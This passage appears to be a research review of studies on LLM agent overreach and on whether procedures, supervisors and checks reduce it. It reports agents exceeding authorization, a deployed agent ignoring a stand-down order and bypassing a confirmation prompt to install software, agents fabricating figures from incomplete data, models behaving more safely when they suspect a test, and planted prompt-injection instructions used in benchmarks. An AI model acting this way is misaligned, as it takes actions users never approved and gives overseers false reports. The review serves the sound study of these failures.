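### Authorization drift

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested agents with no supervisor and no attacker. Authorization drift is their term for overreach, and they distinguish four kinds:

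- Data drift is reading information that the task doesn't require.
- Tool drift is using a tool for an unauthorized purpose.
- Scope drift is acting on people or things outside the request.
- Time drift is saving information or scheduling follow-ups for a task that should simply end.

In one of the 648 tasks, the user wants a poll to choose a meeting time. The agent needs three tool calls to create the poll, close it once four people have voted, and report the winning time. But one tool result includes a field recommending calendar invitations. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the poll, then sent the invitations and saved a summary that nobody had requested. It listed both actions in its final message, but the invitations had already gone out.

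A language model wrote each task with a short authorized route and several tempting extra steps. Two other models attempted each task four times. Cao and colleagues accepted a task automatically only if at least one of the eight runs made all the required calls and at least two drifted. Otherwise, a model revised the task, sometimes by making the temptation stronger, and people reviewed the tasks that still failed. The resulting rates measure how agents behave under temptation, much like the earlier results on overreach in single tasks.

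More capable models generally drifted more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92.3% of its runs and drifted in 57.1%. Five Qwen models with similar completion rates drifted in 43.4% to 60.5% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in only 2.9% of runs but completed just 26.9%. Most tasks didn't require drifting, since at least one run succeeded without it on 86% of them.

The agents tended to drift on the same tasks each time. On tasks where Claude drifted at least once in four runs, it drifted in 86% of the runs on average. If every run had the same independent chance of drifting, that figure would be about 59%. Rerunning a task therefore gives little protection against drift.

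This can happen even in short runs. The researchers designed the tasks to need only two to five authorized calls, and agents most often read unnecessary data in the first half of a run.

What counts as drift is partly a matter of opinion, since some users would welcome the calendar invitations. A person who checked 20 of the tasks also found that six lacked a fully valid authorized route, so the exact rates are uncertain.

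Cao and colleagues compared direct tool use with two general procedures: ReAct-style reasoning between tool calls, and a planner-executor that writes its plan first. The last three columns below, calculated from their published rates, give the share of runs that succeeded without drifting.

| Model | Drift: direct | Drift: ReAct | Drift: planner | Clean success: direct | Clean success: ReAct | Clean success: planner |
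|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 60.5% | 30.4% | 7.7% | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.4% | 33.2% | 25.6% | 52.7% | 43.9% | 31.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 38.9% | 36.1% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 36.6% | 17.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 6.7% | 20.8% | 33.8% | 29.3% | 19.2% |

The procedures reduced drift in seven of eight comparisons, but they reduced task completion in all eight. With the planner, Qwen3.6-35B's completion rate fell from 92.5% to 24.4%, so its apparent restraint was probably in large part a failure to do the work.

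With ReAct, Qwen3.6-35B's rate of clean success rose by almost nine points, because the drop in drift outweighed the lost completions. This case is an exception to Cao and colleagues' conclusion that neither procedure made agents safer while preserving successful work. Neither procedure included an instruction to check the agent's authority, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a check would help.

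### How much a supervisor catches

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent followed a script of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

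| How the group decided | People | Overreach blocked | Decisions per person | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The person set rules in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Yan had no unattended group, but without a supervisor the scripted agent would have carried out all seven overreach actions. Requiring a supervisor to approve every action therefore stopped about four of the seven.

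Not all of the 40% that people let through were mistakes. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance has arguably authorized it, though it wasn't part of the original task. People were also more careful with some actions than others. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% allowed a call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. They blocked about 68% of the overreach other than the airport call.

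Of the three arrangements, rules set in advance are the closest to what a person could leave in place for an unattended run. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. After adjustment, this group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that had to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The comparison wasn't fully randomized, because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone.

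In an unattended run, the software would have to treat an unanswered "ask" as either permission or refusal. With refusal as the default, these participants' rules would have blocked 94% of the overreach. But the rules also covered six of the eleven necessary actions, and the software would have blocked many of those too.

The reviewing model is a more promising alternative. It compared each action with the assigned task and referred ten actions to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. People then approved 46% of that overreach. If the software had refused the ten actions instead of asking, it would have stopped all the overreach but also blocked three necessary actions. The test used only one script with fairly obvious overreach, so a reviewing model might do much worse in real use. Still, the result suggests that a separate check can sometimes be stricter than a person.

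### When "continue" became permission to install

Cuadros and Maiga (2026), in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, describe a real case of overreach at a university laboratory. The lab's main agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a second agent, on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work. The main agent recommended installing a new command-line tool. The second agent objected, and the lab's head agreed to wait. The second agent then told the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

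Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion. He then said "continué", meaning that the agent should keep talking, but the agent replied that it would install the tool "with your approval" and began at once. The first attempt stopped at a confirmation prompt, so the agent ran the command again with an option that skipped it. This installed 107 unwanted skills and overwrote the list of existing ones. The agent then installed a package system-wide and tried an administrator command, which the system blocked.

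The head noticed after twelve minutes and told the agent to stop. The reviewing agent found and removed the system-wide package about 18 hours after the incident began, but it missed the unwanted skills and the damaged list. A fuller investigation found them days later.

The agent had instructions to ask first about anything uncertain and to be resourceful before asking, and nothing determined which took priority. It wrote as if it were seeking approval but didn't wait for an answer. By contrast, the system's refusal of the administrator command worked regardless of how the agent interpreted the conversation. The stand-down order might have worked too if the software had blocked the installation instead of relying on the agent to remember a message.

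Cuadros and Maiga suggest that the forwarded thread made the agent more inclined to act. That is plausible, but a single case can't separate the thread's effect from those of the agent's earlier enthusiasm for the tool or the ambiguous "continué".

### Procedures for runs that last for hours

Anthropic has built several harnesses for coding agents that work for hours without human help. AI Engineer (2026), a conference for developers, summarizes an early version in which one agent turns a short request into a list of features, a progress file and a record of which features pass their tests. A later agent can read these files and continue the work. These files are partly a procedure, but they also give an agent that starts with an empty context information it would otherwise lack.

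An Anthropic engineer later added other components and removed some as the models improved.

| Component | Purpose | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context with a written handover | To stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early as its context filled up | Removed with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Work on one feature at a time | To keep long projects coherent | Removed with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Planner | To expand a short request into a full specification | Kept |
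| Separate evaluator | To test the running application and report faults | Moved from each stage to the end with Opus 4.6 |

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the context resets "dead weight" on Opus 4.5, because that model no longer stopped too soon. The evaluator still helped with work near the limit of what the model could do alone, but the engineer considered it unnecessary for easier work. This fits the coding experiments, where planning helped a weak model that stopped too soon but did little for stronger ones.

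The evaluator didn't work well at first. It found real faults but judged them minor and approved the application. The engineer read its logs and rewrote its instructions several times before its judgements seemed reasonable. Much of the human supervision therefore moved from watching the run to preparing the evaluator.

Anthropic's main comparison was uncontrolled. The engineer gave a single agent and the full harness the same one-sentence request for a game-making program, then personally judged the results. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls, while the harness's game was playable. But the harness cost over twenty times as much, and its planner had expanded the request into a much larger specification. A fair test would have given the single agent the same specification and budget, and repeated the comparison on many requests.

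The engineer later removed components one at a time, which is a better way to find out what each contributes. But the model changed from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 during this work, so it is hard to separate the effects of the better model from those of the simpler harness.

### Varying the procedure and the supervisor together

None of these studies randomizes both the procedure and the presence of a supervisor. Yan varied the form of supervision but kept the agent's actions fixed. Cao and colleagues varied the procedure but had no supervisor in any run.

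A suitable experiment would run the same tasks with and without a procedure, and with and without a person who could answer questions and stop actions. Supervision could make a procedure more or less useful. An instruction to ask before deleting anything may help more when someone is there to answer. A software check that refuses unauthorized actions may help more in unattended runs, because a supervisor would catch some of those actions anyway. Developers therefore can't assume that a procedure tested under supervision will work equally well without it.

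## Is the concentration at traps real, or made by the tests?

The tests exaggerate how concentrated the benefit is at traps, but they probably don't create all of that concentration. Agents usually fail more often at traps than on routine tasks, so a procedure has more failures to prevent there, and even a small experiment can detect the gain. Some researchers have also written a procedure after studying failures on the same tasks they then used to test it. But these flaws don't explain why strong coding agents gained nothing from planning even though they failed a third or more of their routine tasks.

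### Ordinary work and harmful actions in the same study

To compare the benefit at traps with the benefit elsewhere, researchers have to test the same procedure on both kinds of task. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *CLAWSBENCH*. They built working imitations of Slack, Gmail, and Google Calendar, Docs and Drive, and wrote 44 tasks for them. Twenty are ordinary office tasks, such as finding and replacing text in a document. The other 24 give the agent an opportunity to do harm. In one, a comment in a document tells the agent to delete a section.

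A program compares the services' databases before and after each run. An ordinary task scores from 0 to 1, and 0.8 or more counts as a success. A safety task scores from −1 to 1. A score below 0 means the agent did something harmful, and 0.8 or more means it completed the task safely. An agent that does nothing scores 0, so it gets no credit for caution.

The experimenters varied two kinds of text. The skills contain domain knowledge, which consists of commands and parameters for each service. The "meta prompt" contains ten rules and a checklist for use before each action. Five rules concern safety, such as verifying that the person making a request has the authority to make it. The other five concern getting the work done, such as processing every item on a list. In six combinations of model and harness, the agents attempted every task five times with the skills alone and five times with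 both texts.

| Model and harness | Ordinary success: skills | Ordinary success: both | Harmful runs: skills | Harmful runs: both | Safe completions: skills | Safe completions: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenClaw | 22% | 39% | 18% | 23% | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 26% | 41% | 48% | 33% | 20% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 55% | 58% | 18% | 10% | 45% | 48% |
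| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 58% | 56% | 9% | 13% | 33% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 56% | 61% | 21% | 13% | 34% | 50% |
| GLM-5, OpenClaw | 48% | 60% | 29% | 23% | 41% | 48% |

The weakest model, Flash-Lite, gained 15 to 17 points on ordinary tasks from the meta prompt. Sonnet's success rate on ordinary tasks barely changed, while its safe completions rose by about 15 points in both harnesses. This roughly fits the idea that procedures help capable models mainly at traps. GLM-5 is an exception, because it gained more on ordinary tasks than on safety tasks. These differences are imprecise, since many of the rates have 95% confidence intervals that extend 15 points or more in each direction.

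Sonnet's gain on the safety tasks came partly from doing more work. In OpenClaw, it had both more safe completions and more harmful runs with the meta prompt than without it. Of the runs that ended in either outcome, 21% were harmful in both conditions. That share fell in the other five combinations, for example from 38% to 21% for Sonnet in Claude Code.

Li and colleagues conclude that skills increase harmful actions and that the meta prompt counteracts the increase. For Sonnet in Claude Code, they report an interaction of −21.9 points (p = 0.020). Adding the meta prompt lowered the rate of harmful runs from 21% to 13% when the agent had the skills, but raised it from 1% to 15% when it didn't. The interaction is the difference between these changes (−8 − 14 = −22), so nearly two thirds of it comes from the increase without skills. Agents with neither the skills nor the meta prompt did little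 harm because they could hardly do anything. Across the benchmark, 39% to 65% of their runs ended within three steps.

The meta prompt also tells the agent that it can use these services and names some of the commands. This information is probably why the prompt by itself raised Sonnet's ordinary success in OpenClaw from 0% to 58%. The comparison with skills already in place removes most of this advantage, but perhaps not all.

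Few studies have a comparable design. Li and colleagues compared ClawsBench with eleven related benchmarks and found none that both scored safety separately and let experimenters vary the agent's guidance. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) scored correctness and safety in 53,100 runs of 100 everyday tasks. Of the runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% failed a safety criterion. Across eleven models, the choice among five harnesses explained only 0.36% of the variation in pass rates and 4.7% of the variation in safety failures. But each harness has its own prompt, tools and software, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a procedure.

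The two scores also overlap. One safety criterion requires the agent's plan to ensure that someone picks up a child from school. An answer that doesn't mention the pickup fails, although the agent may only have left the plan incomplete.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested procedures on six models, using questions about bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with a user to please them). In one condition, a second copy of the model reviewed each draft answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or incorrect content, and the first copy could then revise it. This lowered the safety score by an average of 0.8 points across models and benchmarks. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, placed the average effect within two points of zero. So a safety review doesn't necessarily improve answers to safety questions. But most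 of the questions were multiple choice, and none required an agent to act on files or accounts.

### How many runs it takes to see a small gain

A null result on routine tasks and a clear gain at traps can both come from the same procedure. Let p₁ be the success rate without the procedure and p₂ the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% two-sided threshold, the number of independent runs needed in each condition is about

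n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

| Success without | Success with | Share of failures prevented | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 40% | about 1,500 |
| 95% | 97.5% | 50% | about 900 |
| 80% | 90% | 50% | about 200 |
| 40% | 70% | 50% | about 40 |

In the last three rows, the procedure prevents half of all failures. An experiment with 100 runs per condition would probably detect this effect at a trap where the agent succeeds 40% of the time, but miss it on a routine task where the agent succeeds 95% of the time. The experimenters might then conclude that the procedure works only at traps.

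Running both conditions on the same tasks can reduce the number of runs. A task that the agent solves in both conditions, or fails in both, gives no information about which condition is better. If d is the share of tasks with different outcomes in the two conditions and δ is the difference in success rates, the number of pairs needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ².

For a rise from 95% to 97%, δ is 0.02. If the two outcomes for a task are unrelated, about 7.7% of pairs will differ, and the experiment still needs about 1,500 pairs. The experiment needs just under 800 pairs if the procedure fixes 3% of tasks and breaks 1%, and just under 400 if it fixes 2% and breaks none. Agents often produce different outcomes on the same task even with identical instructions, which limits how much pairing can help.

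Repeated attempts at one task are also not independent. In a pilot for ClawsBench, the correlation between attempts at the same task was 0.48. With m tasks, k attempts at each and correlation ρ, the effective number of independent runs for estimating a success rate is

mk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Five attempts at each of 20 tasks therefore provide about as much information as 34 independent runs. Even unlimited attempts at those tasks would provide only as much as 20/0.48, or about 42, independent runs. Pairing reduces this problem because an easy task is easy in both conditions. Still, a researcher studying a procedure's effect on routine work in general usually learns more from new tasks than from further attempts at the old ones.

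### When there is little left to gain

In Kariyappa and Suh's test of conflict checks on ordinary requests, the baseline success rate was 98.4%. Even if a check had prevented half of the remaining failures, detecting the gain would have taken about 2,900 independent runs per condition. The result therefore can't rule out that the checks would help on harder ordinary work.

Trap tests rarely have this problem, because researchers often choose tasks that agents fail. Cao and colleagues, for example, favoured tasks on which agents had already overreached. This is a sensible way to find informative tasks, but it leaves more room for a procedure to improve results than a typical routine benchmark does.

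The practical limit can also be well below 100%. In the best single condition in ClawsBench, the agent reliably solved 22 of the 44 tasks and never solved 16. The limit is real if the agent lacks the ability to solve those 16, since a better procedure won't help, but it comes from the benchmark if the tests are rejecting correct answers.

Limited room for improvement doesn't explain why planning had no detectable effect in Fan and colleagues' experiment. Without planning, the three larger models failed an average of 39% of the SWE-Bench Verified tasks. At the favourable end of the margin of error, planning would have raised their success rate by about two percentage points, preventing at most about 5% of their failures. Kariyappa and Suh's output check reduced violations of format and wording rules by 81% to 99%. Both results are shares of failures prevented, so the very large difference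 between them isn't due to different room for improvement.

However, this compares two different procedures, planning and checking for conflicting instructions, and nobody ran the conflict check on the coding tasks. The contrast shows that some procedures greatly reduce failures at some traps, while planning does little for strong models on routine coding. It doesn't show that one procedure would have both effects.

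### Averages that hide opposite effects

An average near zero can hide large gains and losses. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, studied a program that plays a version of Battleship in which some observations are false. The program's reflection step changes how it chooses targets if its predictions have been poor for several turns and a simulation favours another approach. This step doesn't call a language model, so the experiment illustrates the problem with averages but gives no direct evidence about language-model agents.

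The program played each of 18 boards three times with reflection and three times without. Jung and Son measured its play with F1, which combines the accuracy of its shots and the share of ship squares it hit into a score from 0 to 1. Reflection changed the average F1 by only −0.001, and the program won 30 games with it and 31 without. But on individual boards, the change ranged from −0.148 to +0.140. Jung and Son argue that reflection helped when the program had been confused for several turns and hurt when its confidence dipped only briefly.

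That may be right, but chance would also make some boards look better and others worse. With three games per condition, a single game can determine the result for a board. On one board, reflection raised the average score by 0.092. In one of its three pairs of games, the score was 0.609 with reflection and 0.333 without. That difference of 0.276, averaged over the three pairs, accounts for the board's entire gain. Jung and Son also show the changes for only 12 of the 18 boards, selected from those with the largest gains and losses. They could test whether the opposite effects are real by replaying the boards and checking whether the same ones improve.

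Gringras provides a better example, using language models. In one condition, the software split each question into parts, had copies of the model answer the parts separately, and combined the answers. On the same set of 500 sycophancy questions, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change across the two models is a gain of one point, even though each model's score changed by more than 16 points.

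The same thing can happen when a benchmark mixes routine tasks with traps. If a share t of the tasks are traps,

average gain = t × (gain at traps) + (1 − t) × (gain on routine tasks).

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks are traps. A procedure that raises success at the traps by 40 points and lowers it on routine tasks by 2 points raises the average by only 0.1 points. A null result on this benchmark therefore wouldn't show that the procedure has no effect at traps, or that it is harmless on routine tasks.

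### Traps that match the procedure

If the same people write the procedure and the trap, the agent may succeed by recognizing a phrase. Li and colleagues wrote the meta prompt after examining 1,200 runs of 40 tasks from their benchmark, then tested it on the whole benchmark. The prompt's first rule warns against instructions hidden in documents and emails, and its examples include "delete this section" and forwarding material to an address that begins with "external-audit". One test task contains a planted comment telling the agent to delete a section, and another contains a planted request involving an address that also begins with "external-audit".

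An agent could follow this rule in the test without being any better at recognizing a new kind of planted instruction. The scope statement in Qu and colleagues' experiment has a similar problem, since it let an agent match its actions to a list. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they refined their guidance on the tasks they used for testing, and say the measured benefit is an upper limit until someone tests the guidance on new tasks.

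Matching words can also do harm. In another task, an email told the reader to check a review document before updating any contracts. The document prohibited changes until the clients had received notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first reasoned that it should check the document. It then applied the meta prompt's rule that text in an email is not an instruction, and changed all five contracts. The rule was meant to guard against planted instructions, but it led the agent to ignore a legitimate restriction that appeared in the same kind of place.

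A general warning may help much less than guidance based on known failures. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes SafePro, a benchmark of 275 professional tasks on which most models act unsafely about half the time or more. Safety prompts reduced these rates by only 5% to 10%. SafePro's tasks and models differ from those in ClawsBench, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are evidence against the idea that any warning will help at any trap.

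Matched pairs of tasks make it easier to tell whether a procedure prevents harm or makes the agent refuse work in general. *ActBench* (2026) has 300 pairs, each with a benign and a malicious version, and scores both usefulness and safety. Attack success rates ranged from 10.1% to 94.4% across models in the same harness. However, ActBench tests resistance to attackers, and many traps involve only an honest person asking for the wrong thing.

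### Models that recognize a test

A model may be more careful at a staged trap because it suspects a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in conventional evaluations and in real use. A detector classified 98.9% to 100% of the evaluation runs as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. The model explicitly raised the possibility of a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In simulated deployment, which is meant to resemble real use, every measure of test awareness was within 2.6 times its level in real use.

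*SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled robots in hazardous situations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models showed the same pattern. The situations that aroused suspicion may also have looked more dangerous, which could by itself have made the models more careful. Recognizing a test also doesn't always change what a model does. In one run, a model reasoned that the test might reward refusal, then that the expected action was probably to pour a liquid, and it poured the liquid.

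An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could bias a test of procedures in either direction. If suspicion already makes the agent careful without the procedure, the test will understate how much the procedure helps in real use. But a procedure that talks about verifying authority and avoiding harm may itself make a staged trap look more like a test. Suppose that suspicion alone lowers the unsafe rate from 39% to 24%. If the agent is suspicious in 20% of runs without the procedure, the overall unsafe rate is 36%. If the procedure raises that share to 60% and has no other effect, the unsafe rate falls to 30%. The procedure then seems to lower the unsafe rate by six points, but that benefit could disappear in real work that doesn't look like a test.

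Searching a model's written reasoning for suspicion can't rule out that it suspected a test. The scoring instructions in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) note that a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if a real task makes a model suspicious, it will probably do so in real use too, so the test can still be representative. Suspicion caused by artificial files or an unusual set of tools is a bigger problem, because the model won't encounter them in real use.

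### An experiment that could answer the question

A better experiment would vary the procedure and the type of task independently. Each task would have three versions that require the same work. In every version of the charting example, the company requires approval for new libraries. In the routine version, the approval system lists the library as approved, and the user asks for a chart. In the trap version, the library isn't approved, and the user says to skip approval because the work is urgent. In the third version, the user says the same thing, but the approval system shows that the library is already approved. An agent that stops in this version is reacting to the suspicious wording and hasn't checked whether the library is approved.

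Agents would attempt every version with each of four texts:

| Text | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the request and the normal tool descriptions | Measures what the agent does unaided |
| Placebo | Unrelated company information, as long as the full text | Measures the effect of a longer prompt |
| Facts and rules | The approval rule and where to find the approval system, with neutral text to equalize the length | Measures the effect of information |
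| Facts, rules and steps | The same information, plus the procedure | Measures what the steps add |

The most important comparison is between the last two texts. If steps raise success by G_trap at traps and G_routine on routine tasks, G_trap − G_routine measures the concentration. PagerDuty's paired prompts couldn't provide this number because the agent had the company's standards in every run. The researchers should also report the share of failures that the steps prevent, since a difference in percentage points partly depends on how often the agent fails each task without the steps.

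One group should write and freeze the procedure, and another should write the tasks without seeing it. The tasks should include some kinds of trap that the procedure doesn't mention. Researchers should take the underlying work from real use where possible, and choose routine tasks that the agent completes about 60% to 80% of the time. They should also estimate how often the agent suspects it is being tested when given each text.

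If agents succeeded on 80% of routine tasks with or without the steps, while the steps raised success at traps from 40% to 60%, detecting the 20-point interaction would take about 160 independent runs for each combination of text and task version. Showing that the steps make almost no difference on routine tasks would take more runs. With an 80% success rate and no true difference, an equivalence test needs about 1,100 independent runs per condition to show that the effect is within five points of zero, and about 6,900 to show that it is within two. Pairing runs would reduce these numbers, but correlated attempts at the same task would increase them.

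Running each task several times would show whether the steps made the agent more consistent. *BARC-Bench* (2026) uses five attempts and reports the share of tasks on which the agent never acts unsafely. It also counts stopping to ask the user as a separate outcome. This helps because asking is the right response to an unapproved library, but asking about every library only slows the agent down.

The researchers should judge the agent's success by the state of the environment, because model judges make errors and the scoring method can change the conclusion. Gringras found that scoring refusals with a simple keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The researchers would also need the tool logs to see whether the agent checked for approval before installing the library.

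## Why would the benefit gather at traps, and what is it worth in use?

There are three plausible explanations for why procedures help mainly at traps. Training may already have taught capable models the ordinary steps. The environment may expose ordinary errors but not traps. Or a procedure may work by interrupting the agent's next step, which helps only if that step is wrong. Each fits part of the evidence, and all three could be true. Whether a procedure is worth using depends mostly on how often traps occur and how much damage they do.

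### Steps that models have already learned

If a model has learned to read a file before editing it, telling it to do so adds nothing. This would explain why planning raised success only for the smallest model in Fan and colleagues' experiment, and why Anthropic could remove parts of its harness as its models improved.

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, studied how much of a harness's work a model can learn to do itself. They had a harness call a model many times per problem, trained a second model on the recorded calls and answers, and tested whether the second model could do as well alone as the first did with the harness.

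A second model trained on records of a harness's runs usually couldn't match the harness if it was the same size as the model the harness called. On competition maths, Qwen3-1.7B solved about 31% of problems by itself and 43.6% with a harness that called it 85 times per problem to draft and combine solutions. A copy trained on the records levelled off near 36%. Using a model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

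Models could more easily learn to reproduce what simpler harnesses did. In one task, a small model wrote strings of nested brackets, and the harness deleted the last four brackets whenever a checker found a mistake. With a perfect checker, the harness reached 99.6% on familiar kinds of string, and a same-size model trained on its records reached 97.0%. When the mix of brackets changed, the harness reached 87.3%, but the trained model reached at most 68.0%, only slightly better than the untrained model's 65.0%. A model can therefore learn a habit in familiar situations without applying it in others.

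Gai and colleagues also prove a limit for one problem, which is to decide whether a network of one-way links contains a path between two points. The argument has four steps:

1. With a harness, the model only has to look up whether a single link exists. The harness keeps a list of the points it has reached, and for N points it needs at most N² look-ups to find out whether a path exists.
2. Without the harness, the model has to answer from the whole network at once. Under standard assumptions, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which covers what circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can compute.
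3. A short chain of reasoning doesn't take the model beyond this class. If the input has length n and the model writes about c log n symbols from an alphabet of k, the number of possible chains is k^(c log n), which grows only as a power of n. A circuit of moderate size can check them all in parallel.
4. Path-finding is one of the hardest problems in another class, NL. If NL isn't contained in TC⁰, no such model can solve path-finding for every network. Most complexity theorists believe this condition holds, but nobody has proved it.

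The proof doesn't cover models that reason at length, and it concerns search, which a written checklist doesn't involve. Together with the experiments, it suggests that models absorb short, fixed routines more easily than long searches. "Plan, edit, test, report" is a short routine, so a capable model could plausibly have absorbed it.

But "find out who may approve this" is a short routine too, so a model's capacity can't explain why it would still need that instruction. A better explanation may be what training rewards. If training rewards code that passes its tests, an agent earns the same reward whether or not it asked for approval. It would learn to run tests, but that reward wouldn't train it to check authority. Gai and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

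*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models learn some steps through training and not others. In its system, HASP, small programs check the agent's proposed next action and change it or add a comment if the situation resembles a known kind of failure. After training on the corrected runs, the model no longer triggered the program for failed searches in any of the cases where it had done so before, but it still triggered the one for breaking up complex questions. However, the cases in which a program no longer had to act accounted for only 8% to 38% of the gain in accuracy. The trained model also searched and read more.

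### Errors with and without a message

Agents are much better at noticing a fault when a tool reports an error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) put one fault into each run of 24 multi-step tasks with six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of comparable runs with no fault, so they may have actually detected the wrong value in fewer than 58.8% of runs.

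*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a run in which a tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent missed the fault and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Across four models, agents confidently gave a wrong answer in 38.3% of runs with incomplete data and 15.3% of runs where the system denied access to a file. When access was denied, they usually admitted they couldn't finish.

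Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the reply caused the difference by keeping the tasks and the position of the fault the same and changing only what the tool returned. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal. This supports the view that ordinary errors do little harm where feedback is rich, as on the coding benchmarks. Extra guidance may also add little once there is an error message. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), agents that write database queries do about as well with raw error messages as with more detailed feedback.

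However, missing feedback explains why there are failures left to prevent, not whether a procedure will prevent them. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The models noticed 60.6% of the plausible wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to make up a value. False answers fell from 15% to 6% when the system denied access, but went from 38% to 40% when data was missing. An agent that hasn't noticed that data is missing has no reason to think the instruction applies.

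A procedure therefore has to produce evidence that normal work doesn't, as Rodrigues and colleagues' software did by measuring each finished part. For a truncated table, the procedure could count the rows in the source and compare that number with the number of rows the agent received.

The evidence on whether more reasoning would help is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, while correct answers stayed at about 45.5%. Reasoning seems to have made agents more likely to admit failure without making them succeed more often. Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary versions of the same models. These results may not conflict, because Kraishan judged detection from what the agent said next, so a reasoning model that noticed a fault but didn't mention it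 would count as having missed it.

### Interrupting the next step

A check can save a run that is about to fail, but it can also disrupt one that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured both effects. They trained a small critic model to predict during a run whether the agent would fail. When the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning.

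Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without interruptions, g the share of those failures that interruptions turn into successes, and d the share of successes that they turn into failures. Then

change in success = p × g − (1 − p) × d,

and interruptions help only if p is greater than d / (g + d).

The critic distinguished failing runs from successful ones well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but interruptions didn't help on HotpotQA questions, which the agents usually answered correctly. They helped slightly on simulated household tasks, which the agents usually failed. The table shows the best of four versions of the interruption for each task.

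| Model | HotpotQA: uninterrupted | HotpotQA: interrupted | Household tasks: uninterrupted | Household tasks: interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

In a pilot with 50 household tasks, interruptions turned about 12% of Qwen's failures into successes and about 56% of its successes into failures. At those rates, interruptions would help on balance only if Qwen failed more than about 82% of the tasks (0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56)), and it failed 89%. The 56% estimate is rough because Qwen succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks per run. It is probably also too high, because Qwen might have failed some of those tasks on a second attempt even without an interruption.

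Much of the harm on HotpotQA came from the interruptions themselves. Qwen's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 51.0% with the critic at its standard setting, and to 49.0% when the software interrupted just as often without using the critic's predictions. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately.

This interruption is harsher than most procedures because it tells the agent it is probably failing without identifying a mistake. A question such as "is this library approved?" lets the agent carry on if the answer is yes. Kariyappa and Suh's checks for conflicting instructions barely changed accuracy on ordinary requests, so a specific check can apparently avoid most of this harm.

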